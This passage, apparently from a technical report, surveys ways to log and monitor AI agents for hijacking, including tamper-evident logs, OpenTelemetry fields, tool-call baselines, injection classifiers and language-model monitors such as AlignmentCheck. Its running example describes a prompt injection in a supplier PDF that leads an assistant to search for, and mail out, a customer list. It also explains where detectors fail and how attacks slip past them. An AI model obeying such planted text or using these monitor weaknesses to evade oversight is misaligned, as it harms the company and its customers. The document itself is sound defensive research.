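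The program that executes the tool calls should write the record itself, rather than ask the model to describe its actions, and the agent should not be able to edit that record. Zhang and colleagues use an append-only store in an isolated environment. The agents' systems can add events to it, but the agents can't read or change earlier ones. They assume that attackers cannot tamper with this store, so their detection results don't measure how well it would resist tampering.

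An append-only store can still contain false records, and it will lack any event that nothing recorded. Numbering the records consecutively exposes gaps. Each record can also include a fingerprint of the previous one, a short value calculated from its contents that changes if they change. This exposes later edits, provided that the company keeps the latest fingerprint somewhere else. The company can also compare the records with an independent log. If the mail server lists a message from the assistant's account and the records contain no matching `send_mail` call, something sent the message by an unrecorded route.

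### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats for telemetry, the data that programs emit about how they run. Its main unit for tracing is the span, a timed record of one operation with a link to the operation that started it. The project's conventions for generative AI give standard names to fields such as the model, the tool and its arguments. A company can then apply a detector written for one framework's logs to another's with less translation.

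The conventions are still changing. According to Wang of TrueFoundry, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. They also cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and describe how to carry a trace's identifier across that connection. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A detection rule that uses the old name could stop matching without producing an error, and staff could mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of misuse. Companies should record which version they use and test their rules after each update.

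The default settings matter more than the names. The pre-move version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name and call identifier, but makes recording its arguments and results opt-in. Capturing instructions, user messages and model outputs is also opt-in. Under these defaults, the invoice log would show that `read_file` and `send_mail` had run, but not the planted text or the recipient's address.

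| Field in the record | OpenTelemetry field | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time and parent step | Part of every span | The parent link does not show where data came from |
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Only when available |
| User | None in the generative AI list | The company must add one |
| Agent identity | `gen_ai.agent.id`, with name and version | Identifies the software, not who authorised it |
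| Model and prompt | `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.prompt.name` | No separate field for the prompt's version |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | |
| Arguments and observation | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| Source of each piece of text | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Identifies a database or document store, not the origin of a phrase |
| Policy decision | None in the generative AI list | The company must add one |

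The field names come from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* conventions. The company TinyFish argues that these suit a developer tracing a failure better than an auditor who needs to know who authorised the agent and within what limits. This criticism is fair, and it applies to security analysts too. Companies can add their own fields for the user and the policy decision, but other tools may not recognise them.

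### Provenance graphs

A trace lists events in order, whereas a provenance graph shows how they are connected. Its nodes are processes, files, messages and similar objects, and its edges run from each cause to what it affected.

In the invoice example, an edge runs from Halden's email to the attached PDF, and another from the PDF to the text that `read_file` returned at step 4. Edges run from that text to the €620 payment, which takes its amount from the text, and to the `send_mail` call, which takes its outside address from it. A separate path runs from the customer file through `read_file` at step 6 to the same `send_mail` call, which attaches the list. An edge connects that call to the message that left the company. The user's request connects to both payments, but it doesn't supply the message's recipient or attachment.

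An analyst who receives an alert about the outgoing message can follow the edges backwards to the PDF and the email that delivered it. If the graph covers more than one session, the analyst could also follow the edges forwards from the PDF to find any other session that had read it. An analyst could use the same method to trace an action back to a memory that an agent stored weeks earlier. Detectors can also use the graph. Zhang and colleagues cite one system, TraceAegis, that looks for deviations in provenance data.

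This graph leaves out many possible influences. The model reads all the accumulated text before each call, so anything that arrived before step 7 could have affected the email, including Northgate's harmless invoice. A graph of every possible influence would connect each action to almost everything before it. The edges above mostly follow matching details, such as the address that appears in both the PDF and the call. They show where those details came from, but not why the agent began searching for the customer list at step 5. An analyst would have to infer that from the planted text.

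### Storage, secrets and retention

Full records can become large because an agent's input grows at every step. Suppose each step adds one unit of text. If the log saves the whole accumulated text after each of *n* steps, it stores *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units, which is 5,050 units for a 100-step session. Storing each observation once and referring to it afterwards takes much less space, since the same session then adds only 100 units of text plus the references. For production systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, OpenTelemetry similarly recommends keeping content in external storage and putting references to it in the spans.

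Many telemetry systems save money by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to estimate average delays, but sampling could discard the only hijacked session of the month. OpenTelemetry advises that software that uploads content to external storage should do so even if the system doesn't keep the corresponding span.

The log can also become a target. If it stores the full observation from step 6, it contains a second copy of the 2,300 customer names the thief wanted, available to anyone who can read the log. Passwords and access keys can also enter the log through arguments or files, so the company should remove them before saving the record. If the contents are stored separately, most staff can see which tools the agent used and when, while only a few investigators can open the contents.

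Removing personal data can destroy evidence too. A filter that deletes every email address would delete the outside address at both step 4 and step 7. The company could instead use a secret key to replace each address with the same code each time it appears. A detector could then match the two, and an authorised investigator could recover the original from a protected store. Wang of TrueFoundry describes an option in its gateway that removes inputs and outputs from exported data but keeps structural information such as delays and model names. This option reduces exposure, but a detector that receives only the exported data can't check recipients.

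Logs have to be kept long enough to cover attacks that take weeks to appear, such as the poisoning of Gemini's memory. One compromise is to keep the small structural fields longer than the contents, and to suspend deletion when an investigation begins.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum contents, such as the period of each use and the people who verified the results, only for certain remote biometric identification systems. Other articles require providers and the organisations using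 the systems to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

An assistant that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk. A system that scores job applicants normally would, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as machinery and medical devices.

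## Detecting unusual sequences of tool calls with rules and baselines

With a good log, a company can compare each session with a description of how the agent should behave. Staff can write the description as rules, or software can learn it from harmless traces. Either way, the detector looks for steps that don't fit the description, so it can work without recognising the planted text that caused them.

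### Rules and permitted workflows

Written rules are a form of specification-based detection. For the invoice task, the company could supplement the earlier rules on recipients and purchase orders with a rule that `read_file` may open only attachments to messages that `read_mail` returned. The hijacked assistant breaks this rule at step 6, when it opens the customer list.

Rules can also cover the order of calls. The company draws a graph showing which calls may follow which in the job. The assistant may call `read_file` after `read_mail`, and `pay_invoice` after `read_file`. After a payment, it may read another file or mail the user a summary. A program checks each session against the graph and raises an alert when the assistant makes a call that the graph doesn't permit. The harmless invoice session passes, but the hijacked one triggers an alert at step 5, when the assistant calls `search_files`,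 two steps before the list leaves the company.

Engineers have already built such graphs, though mostly to help agents follow a procedure. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes several examples, including SOP-Agent, which turns a standard operating procedure into a decision graph that restricts the agent's actions at each point. PolicyGuide itself uses the workflow as a safeguard, with a separate verifier that tracks the agent's progress and shows it which required steps it has not completed. The paper also cites FlowBench, a 2024 test in which even strong models struggled to follow supplied workflows reliably. Newer models may do better, but a departure from the workflow could still be an ordinary mistake rather than a hijack.

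Rules can also come from past failures. *AgentGuard* (2026) starts with coding-agent traces that reviewers have identified as failures. It finds recurring patterns, turns them into conditional rules, merges the ones that overlap, and activates only those relevant to the current instruction. People therefore don't have to anticipate every problem. However, the method shares the main weakness of signature detection, because it has no rule for a new kind of failure until someone has reviewed an example.

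### From system calls to tool calls

The alternative is to learn what is normal. Denning's 1987 model built statistical profiles of users. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied a similar idea to programs. They recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program, and defined "normal" by which calls tend to occur close together. In their initial experiments, this definition stayed stable while standard Unix programs ran normally, and it detected several common intrusions involving the mail program `sendmail` and the printing program `lpr`. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later gave evidence that short sequences of system calls distinguish normal from abnormal operation in several common Unix programs.

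The method is easy to try on tool calls. The harmless invoice session contains four different pairs of neighbouring calls:

- `read_mail`, `read_file`
- `read_file`, `pay_invoice`
- `pay_invoice`, `read_file`
- `pay_invoice`, `send_mail`

Four of the eight pairs in the hijacked session are new. The assistant goes from reading a file to searching, from searching to reading, from reading to sending mail, and from sending mail to paying. A detector that had seen only the harmless session would flag all four without any description of the attack.

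It would also raise an alert on any other session with a new pair, including a harmless one in which the assistant searched for a missing purchase order. Researchers criticised the system-call method for producing too many false alarms and for missing attackers who imitated normal sequences, and both criticisms also apply to tool calls.

### A transition model

Counting how often each pair occurs gives a more useful score than checking whether it has occurred at all. A transition model estimates the probability *p* of the next tool from the current one. The surprise of a call, in bits, is

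surprise = log₂(1/*p*).

A call to which the model assigns a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, and the surprise rises by one bit each time the probability halves. As an invented example, suppose the company's harmless traces contain 1,000 steps that immediately follow `read_file`.

| Next tool | Count | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay_invoice` | 700 | 0.700 | 0.5 bits |
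| `send_mail` | 250 | 0.250 | 2.0 bits |
| `read_file` | 45 | 0.045 | 4.5 bits |
| `search_files` | 5 | 0.005 | 7.6 bits |

If the company sets the alert threshold at 7 bits, the search at step 5 of the hijacked session raises an alert, but the payments do not. The five searches in the table, however, came from harmless sessions. At the same rate, 10,000 sessions a month with two file reads each, as in the earlier example, would produce about 100 false alerts a month.

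`read_mail` never follows `read_file` in these traces, so its estimated probability is 0 and its surprise is infinite. A common fix is to add one to every count. With five tools, the total becomes 1,005 and the probability of `read_mail` becomes 1/1,005, for a surprise of about 10 bits. This is still high enough for an alert, but the call no longer counts as impossible just because the training data has no example of it.

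The company also has to decide how to score a whole session. The hijacked session has three steps after `read_file`, with surprises of 0.5, 7.6 and 2.0 bits, which average 3.4. If the assistant had also paid 20 ordinary invoices, the average would fall to 0.9 and the theft would be hard to detect. Using the highest value avoids this, but gives long harmless sessions more chances to cross the threshold.

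The model also ignores the arguments of tool calls, which is a larger problem. At step 7, mailing the customer list to a stranger scores only 2 bits, the same as mailing a summary to the user. The alert in this session depends entirely on the search. If the assistant had already opened the customer list for a legitimate reason, the theft would not have required a search, so the model would not have flagged it.

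One remedy is to count mail to known and new addresses separately. If 249 of the 250 messages in the table went to known addresses and one went to a new address, mail to a new address would have a surprise of about 10 bits. But that estimate rests on a single message, because each added detail divides the same data into smaller groups. The company would need many more traces to estimate the effects of attachments, amounts and earlier calls as well.

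### Praetor: an automaton with limits on arguments

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a system that uses more of the session's history and also checks arguments. It compiles harmless traces into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Each state consists of a tool and up to three tools called immediately before it. A call to `send_mail` after `read_file` and `pay_invoice` therefore has a different state from a call after `search_files` and `read_file`. By default, Praetor drops states observed fewer than three times, so that a single odd session doesn't become part of the profile.

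Each permitted move also has limits on its arguments. For a number, Praetor takes the range in the harmless traces and widens it by 5%. For text, it converts each value into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts new values within a set distance of the centre of the harmless ones. It can also require a value to exactly match an entry in a list. A gateway checks every call before it runs and blocks any call that doesn't match a permitted move or falls outside the limits. This check adds about 2.2 milliseconds.

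Dang's example is a customer-service agent that normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. Because of a planted instruction, it tries to send an email straight after reading the ticket. The address is valid and the agent has permission to send mail, so a check on that call alone might let it through. Praetor blocks the call because the profile contains no move from reading a ticket directly to sending mail. This check would help less with the office assistant, which often sends mail after reading a file. In that case, the limit on recipients would have to stop the theft.

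With Praetor in place, attacks in Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents, succeeded 5.6% of the time on average across five scenarios. In the three scenarios with structured workflows, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.8% for Aegis, a scanner that checks each call by itself. Attacks made up of individually harmless calls had got past Aegis up to 75% of the time, while none of the multi-step attacks in structured workflows got past Praetor. Praetor also caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail. At the company's volume, that rate would mean about 200 interrupted jobs a month, because Praetor stops the work instead of sending an alert for an analyst to review.

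Another test suggests that the limits on arguments are essential. Dang generated 1,000 theft attempts by splicing harmful calls into traces. Only 14 followed a permitted sequence, and the text limits stopped all 14. With so few cases, though, the true share getting past those limits could be as high as 23%. In a separate test, adaptive attacks got past unmaintained text limits 18% of the time. Dang concludes that exact lists of permitted values must be the final protection for sensitive arguments.

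For the office assistant, this means keeping a list of approved recipients rather than accepting any address that resembles earlier ones. A learned numeric range would also be a poor check on the inflated invoice. If ordinary payments to all suppliers run from €50 to €10,000, €6,200 falls well within the range, so the company still needs the explicit rule that compares each payment with its purchase order.

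### TraceAegis: learning the workflow and its conditions

Praetor's limits apply to individual arguments, so they cannot easily express relationships between arguments, such as that a patient with knee pain should see an orthopaedic department. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn such relationships from gateway logs, which record the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

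First, it arranges the tools in levels. A tool's starting level is its earliest position in any harmless trace. An algorithm then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces. Tools that appear in either order end up on the same level. In the researchers' clinic example, the agent gets a list of symptom keywords (A1), asks for recommended departments (A2), and fetches checklists from orthopaedics (B) and psychiatry (M). It may contact the departments in either order, so B and M share a level.

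Next, it uses the levels to split each trace into smaller execution units. The trace A1 → A2 → B → M becomes A1 → A2 → B and A1 → A2 → M. The system can then learn what an orthopaedic referral and a psychiatric referral each require, without an example of every combination of departments.

A language model then writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to an orthopaedic referral". Another step merges the rules from units with the same sequence of tools. If a second unit contains arm pain, the merged rule covers knee and arm pain. The model is told to keep conditions that appear in most examples and drop outliers.

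When a new trace arrives, the system splits it in the same way and applies two checks. The structural check asks whether each unit's sequence has occurred before. If it has, a language model carries out the semantic check, which compares the details with the learned conditions. A trace *P* is normal only if it passes both:

Normal(*P*) = Struc(*P*) and Sem(*P*).

If an agent uses a familiar sequence of tool calls to send a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department, the sequence passes the structural check but fails the semantic one.

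The level system works best when a job moves in one direction. The office assistant reads an invoice, pays it, and then reads the next one. Under the published algorithm, this loop would put `read_file` and `pay_invoice` on the same level, so the system would not learn that reading should come before paying. The company could avoid this by dividing the trace into one segment per invoice before running the algorithm.

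Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from two simulated agents, one for clinic triage and one for company purchasing. It has 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence, and the rest contain a familiar sequence with the wrong details. They compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging the traces directly, and reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when both precision and recall are high.

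| Agent | Language model | F1 when judging directly | F1 with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic triage | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| Clinic triage | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.648 | 0.936 |

The semantic check's performance depends heavily on the language model. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis found all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model tested. For familiar sequences with wrong details, it found 130 of 150 with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The levels matter most overall. With DeepSeek-V3, removing them lowered F1 on the clinic agent from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the learned conditions lowered it only to 0.908.

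A technology company's red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to test them, also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It found 132 of 140 altered sequences, which is good recall, but Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for that trial.

The best clinic result works out to about 10 false alarms on 300 harmless traces, or 3%. If the office assistant's detector did equally well, it would catch about 19 of the 20 hijacks in 10,000 sessions and raise about 330 false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis needs templates for each scenario. A company with many different agents would have to collect harmless traces and build a separate profile for each.

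### Sequence and graph models

A neural network can learn patterns in whole sequences without anyone choosing states or levels. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains one on 5,752 harmless traces to judge whether a plan suits the user's task and whether its steps are in a sensible order.

For the first question, the network turns the task and the sequence of steps into two lists of numbers. Training moves each task closer to its own plan and further from other tasks' plans. For the second, the network compresses the sequence and tries to reconstruct it, on the assumption that it will reconstruct ordinary sequences better than disordered ones. Training minimises the combined error

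*L* = *L*(task match) + 0.5 × *L*(reconstruction).

Combining the task match with reconstruction gave an F1 of 0.92 on a validation set, compared with 0.82 for the task match alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone. Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps together reached at most 0.69. Advani explains that averaging dilutes the abnormal steps, just as it diluted the 20 extra payments in the transition model.

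In tests on two datasets, Trajectory Guard's F1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. GPT-5 had created the abnormal traces by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones, such as closing the music app halfway through a search for new releases. Many of these steps are closer to mistakes than to attacks. Trajectory Guard also found 86% of 3,802 abnormal traces from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures from systems with several agents, but those sets contained no harmless traces, so they can't be used to measure its false-positive rate. It takes about 32 milliseconds per trace on a graphics processor, while the language models that Advani tested on the same task took more than half a second. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on traces with two to five steps to 0.87 on those with 11 or more.

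*Skynet* (2026) represents each workflow as a graph and also trains only on harmless examples. It stores several typical patterns of harmless behaviour, which suits an agent with more than one regular job. Its threshold is based on the scores of harmless workflows. For example, a threshold above 99% of those scores should give a false-positive rate of about 1% if future harmless workflows resemble the sample. Skynet can score an unfinished session after each step, so it could raise an alert before the agent completes a theft.

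Graphs are particularly useful when several agents work together. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent and tool as a node, and each message or call as an edge. It first maps every interaction the multi-agent system's design allows, then records which ones occur. A language model checks individual nodes and edges for signs of trouble, and SentinelAgent compares longer paths with a library of attack paths. If a path looks suspicious but none of its parts do, SentinelAgent refers it to a person.

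In one test, He and colleagues used SentinelAgent to monitor an email assistant with three agents, which classify messages, summarise them and write replies. In one attack, a malicious email caused the third agent to send an unauthorised reply. Legitimate automatic replies followed the same path, so SentinelAgent also relied on other evidence, such as instructions in the email and an unauthorised recipient. It detected both attacks on the email assistant, but He and colleagues report only case studies, without recall or false-positive rates. They also warn that treating every unpredicted path as an attack would cause many false positives.

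### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Anomaly detection for agents is also becoming a commercial service. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026, according to *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). It reads OpenTelemetry logs and traces from agents that customers build with Google's development kit and run on its platform. Lightweight statistical and machine-learning models scan all the traffic, then a language model examines the unusual sessions and explains in plain language what triggered each finding. Another layer inspects individual tool calls and their arguments.

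Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* says that the service flags five kinds of problem:

- tool misuse, including dangerous combinations of tools, altered arguments and indirect prompt injection
- identity and privilege abuse, including confused deputies
- cascading failures, such as endless loops and repeated retries
- rogue agents that abandon their role or bypass safeguards
- excessive use of computing power, tokens or bandwidth

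The first four come from the OWASP list, which has no category for operator misuse. The overview gives no recall, precision or false-positive rate for any of the five, so customers would need to test the service on their own sessions before deciding how much to rely on it. Google is working on a way for customers to write their own detectors and check them against past traffic, which would make this testing easier.

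The service analyses sessions separately from the running agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but a finding may arrive after the harmful call. The service requires customers to record prompts and responses, which the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out by default.

Pogorelec gives an example of what the first layer might flag. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls `list_inventory` repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. These calls cause no errors and break no explicit policy. Someone could be stealing the catalogue, or an employee could be counting stock.

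### Unusual does not mean malicious

The inventory example illustrates an old objection to anomaly detection. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that unusual activity is not necessarily malicious. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) cites them for the view that detecting intrusions as anomalies does not fit the closed-world assumption of most machine learning.

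In a closed world, the training data represents every category the system will encounter. A spam filter, for example, learns from both spam and ordinary mail. A detector trained only on harmless traces has no examples of attacks. It can measure how much a new session differs from the training data, but an attack and an unfamiliar but harmless session can differ by the same amount. In the transition model, a search for the customer list and a search for a missing purchase order both score 7.6 bits.

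The objection should apply even more strongly to general-purpose agents than to the Unix programs that Forrest and colleagues studied. A mail program's developers decide what it can do when they write it. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as creating new functionality from natural-language instructions. A user can ask for a combination of actions that nobody has requested before, and the agent may produce an unusual trace just by carrying out the request.

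The average surprise, or entropy, gives a way to measure this problem. After `read_file`, the office assistant's calls have an average surprise of

0.7 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.045 × 4.47 + 0.005 × 7.64 ≈ 1.1 bits.

A search at 7.6 bits stands out. If a general assistant used 50 tools equally often, every call would have a surprise of log₂(50), or about 5.6 bits, so the model could not distinguish a hijack from ordinary work. Real agents don't choose tools that evenly, but a rare call is weaker evidence of a hijack when an agent's work is more varied.

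The best reply to Sommer and Paxson is that an agent with a narrow job has a narrow range of normal behavior. Dang designed Praetor for agents with one role, a small, stable set of tools, and a well-defined task. He expects more varied agents to need more states and to fail more often on harmless tasks. His results fit this view. The average attack success rate was 5.6% across five scenarios and 2.2% across the three structured ones, which implies a rate of about 11% in the other two if both averages weight the scenarios equally. TraceAegis also did well on agents with largely fixed workflows. These results support using baselines for an invoice assistant, but they are much weaker evidence for using them with a general assistant that handles whatever its user types.

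Baselines have limits even for narrow agents. An invoice assistant may have rare legitimate jobs, such as a yearly mailing to an auditor. A new tool or a replacement model can suddenly change its normal behaviour, and detectors may perform badly on tools absent from their training data. A narrow baseline also does not expose harm that follows the usual routine, such as an inflated invoice or an employee's false payment demands.

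When an agent's job is very narrow, the company may be able to block a tool instead of alerting on its use. If the company finds from its baseline that paying invoices almost never requires `search_files`, it can write a rule that removes the tool from that task, and handle the few exceptions by hand. An analyst then no longer has to review about 100 harmless searches a month.

For agents that need more freedom, a detector needs more evidence than the rarity of a sequence. It can compare the agent's plan with the user's task, as Trajectory Guard does, since an unusual plan may be reasonable for an unusual request. It can also use the source field in the log. A rare search that the user requested is probably harmless, but a rare search followed by an email to an address from a supplier's PDF deserves immediate attention. Matching an address is simple, but deciding whether a request justifies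 an action usually requires a detector that can interpret language, such as a language-model monitor.

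## Judging what the agent reads and does: classifiers, language-model monitors and activation probes

Four kinds of detector analyze the content of a session instead of counting its tool calls. How early each can raise an alert depends on its input. The table applies them to the hijacked invoice session, assuming each works as intended.

| Detector | What it reads | Earliest alert in the hijacked session | Harm it is likely to miss |
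|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Each piece of text before the agent receives it | Step 4, when Halden's PDF arrives | False data, such as an inflated invoice |
| Language-model monitor | The user's request and the agent's actions | Step 5, when the assistant searches for the customer list | Harm that the user requests |
| Fine-tuned verifier | The whole trace so far | The next scheduled check from step 5 onwards | Kinds of error absent from its training data |
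| Activation probe | The internal states of the agent's model | After step 4, before the assistant starts the search | False data, such as an inflated invoice |

### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned on examples of ordinary text and of text with planted instructions. It runs between the tools and the agent, so when `read_file` returns Halden's PDF, the classifier scores the text before the agent sees it. If the score crosses a threshold, the surrounding program either withholds the text or stops the task and asks a person what to do, so the agent never reads the request for the customer list.

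These models need little compute to run. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which checks text for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. The smaller version has 22 million parameters and takes about 19 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor. The larger version has 86 million and takes about 92 milliseconds.

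False alarms can be a much bigger problem than the computation, because each one may stop a job. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured false alarms by running fifteen classifiers on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing prompt injection. Liu executed the tool calls that AgentDojo lists as the solution to each task, without an agent or any planted text, which gave 339 outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks and repeated the calls, so any output that changed had to contain attack text.

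The table shows six of the fifteen classifiers. The figures for harmless outputs and stopped tasks use each classifier's default threshold. The last three columns show the share of attacks each classifier caught after Liu adjusted its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless text in the same test. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents, and BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

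| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
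| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Five of the fifteen classifiers flagged less than 1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, but ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The share of tasks is so much higher because a single false alarm stops a whole task. If a classifier flags a share *f* of harmless outputs and a task has *n* of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

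1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ,

provided that the alarms are independent. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 outputs, which gives 71% for ProtectAI v2, close to the measured figure. The office assistant's harmless session has six outputs. A classifier that flagged 1% of them would interrupt about 6% of such sessions, or nearly 600 of the invented company's 10,000 a month.

The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that read only "Password updated." ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so tests on ordinary prose would not have predicted this problem. The format of tool outputs seems to be part of the cause. Another classifier, Sheltron, accepts a label for the type of text, and its false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other".

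Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also make a classifier miss most attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 2.1% of AgentDojo's attacks, although it led all fifteen classifiers on BIPIA with 95.1%. Liu traces the difference to PIGuard's published training data, which includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. The training data also includes 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench's tool outputs, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 texts and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on the texts as short prompts didn't help it detect them inside tool outputs. Horizon-Labs led on both AgentDojo and τ-bench. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between that data and the tests.

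A classifier can therefore perform worse in an agent than its developer's figures suggest. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on a private English benchmark of direct attacks. At the same false-positive rate, Liu found that it caught 69.4% of attacks on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench. Even these results are optimistic, because Liu chose the thresholds using the test data and used only published attacks, not ones adapted to each classifier.

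Liu also gave each tool output, along with the user's request, to two general language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the two agent tests, fewer than the best classifiers. Liu tried only one prompt, so a better one might help, but it is hard to judge from a document alone whether the agent will do something the user didn't want.

### Language-model monitors

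A language-model monitor judges the agent's actions. The best-known open example is AlignmentCheck, an experimental monitor that Meta released alongside Prompt Guard 2. It sends a second language model a prompt containing a few examples, the user's request and a record of the agent's work so far. This model judges whether the latest step pursues a goal that the user did not set, and AlignmentCheck can stop the agent if it does. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of an AI travel-planning agent that reads a review page containing a planted request for the user's chat history. AlignmentCheck should raise an alert when the agent switches from planning the trip to summarising the chat, before any data reaches the attacker.

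In the invoice session, the monitor would compare the user's request to pay this month's invoices with the assistant's search for the customer list at step 5. The search doesn't help pay the invoices, so the monitor should flag it. If the user had also asked the assistant to send the list to a new auditor, the same search would fit the request and the monitor should allow it.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck's released prompt, which included each tool's name and arguments but not its output. Planted text could reach the monitor only if the agent copied some of it into a call, so a hostile document had less opportunity to mislead the monitor. But the monitor also couldn't check whether a document justified an action. If the user had told the agent to do whatever the auditor's email asked, the monitor would have had to judge the resulting calls without seeing the email.

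Abbasi and colleagues compared detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a random hijacked trace scores higher than a random harmless one. On recorded AgentDojo runs, AlignmentCheck reached 0.930 using Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Detectors trained on a different benchmark, AgentDrift, scored only 0.47 to 0.52 on the same runs, about as good as guessing. AlignmentCheck may do better because it judges each session against the user's request, so it doesn't need training on a particular set of tools. Despite its high AUROC, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false at an attack rate of 2%.

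The monitor is also limited because it judges the agent's actions against the user's request. An open-ended request such as "deal with my inbox" gives it little to compare them with. It would probably also miss the inflated invoice and an employee's false payment demands, since both fit the request. It could catch the payment demands only if it were also prompted to check whether the request itself was harmful.

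### Verifiers that locate the faulty step

An analyst can't always tell from an alert on one action where the problem began. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model to read a whole trace, judge whether it is normal, and identify the first faulty step.

This training required traces with errors at known positions. The researchers took good traces from 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and web navigation, and inserted an error at a chosen step of each. A language model then continued the trace as though the agent had made that error. Some errors, such as a call with invalid arguments, caused the task to fail. Others made the agent waste steps or continue after the task was finished or had become impossible. The researchers paired each faulty trace with its original, for a total of 63,484.

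On new traces from the same tasks, TrajAD's recall was 82.5%, compared with 69.0% for the same model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference to locating the error. TrajAD identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the original model. The researchers required a description because models in early tests picked the right step about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying the actual error.

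They also trained a version without traces from one area, tasks in simulated physical environments, and tested it on those tasks. Detection was nearly as good as with full training, but the rate at which it located the correct step fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. When an agent starts doing a new kind of work, the step number is therefore likely to be less reliable than the verdict.

For the hijacked invoice session, the ideal answer would be step 5, so an analyst could start reading there. TrajAD's results don't show that it would identify this step, because all the errors in its data are procedural mistakes, not attacks. A hijacked assistant can search for a list, open it and mail it without an invalid argument or a wasted step. To catch hijacks with this type of verifier, a company would need to train it on hijacked traces as well.

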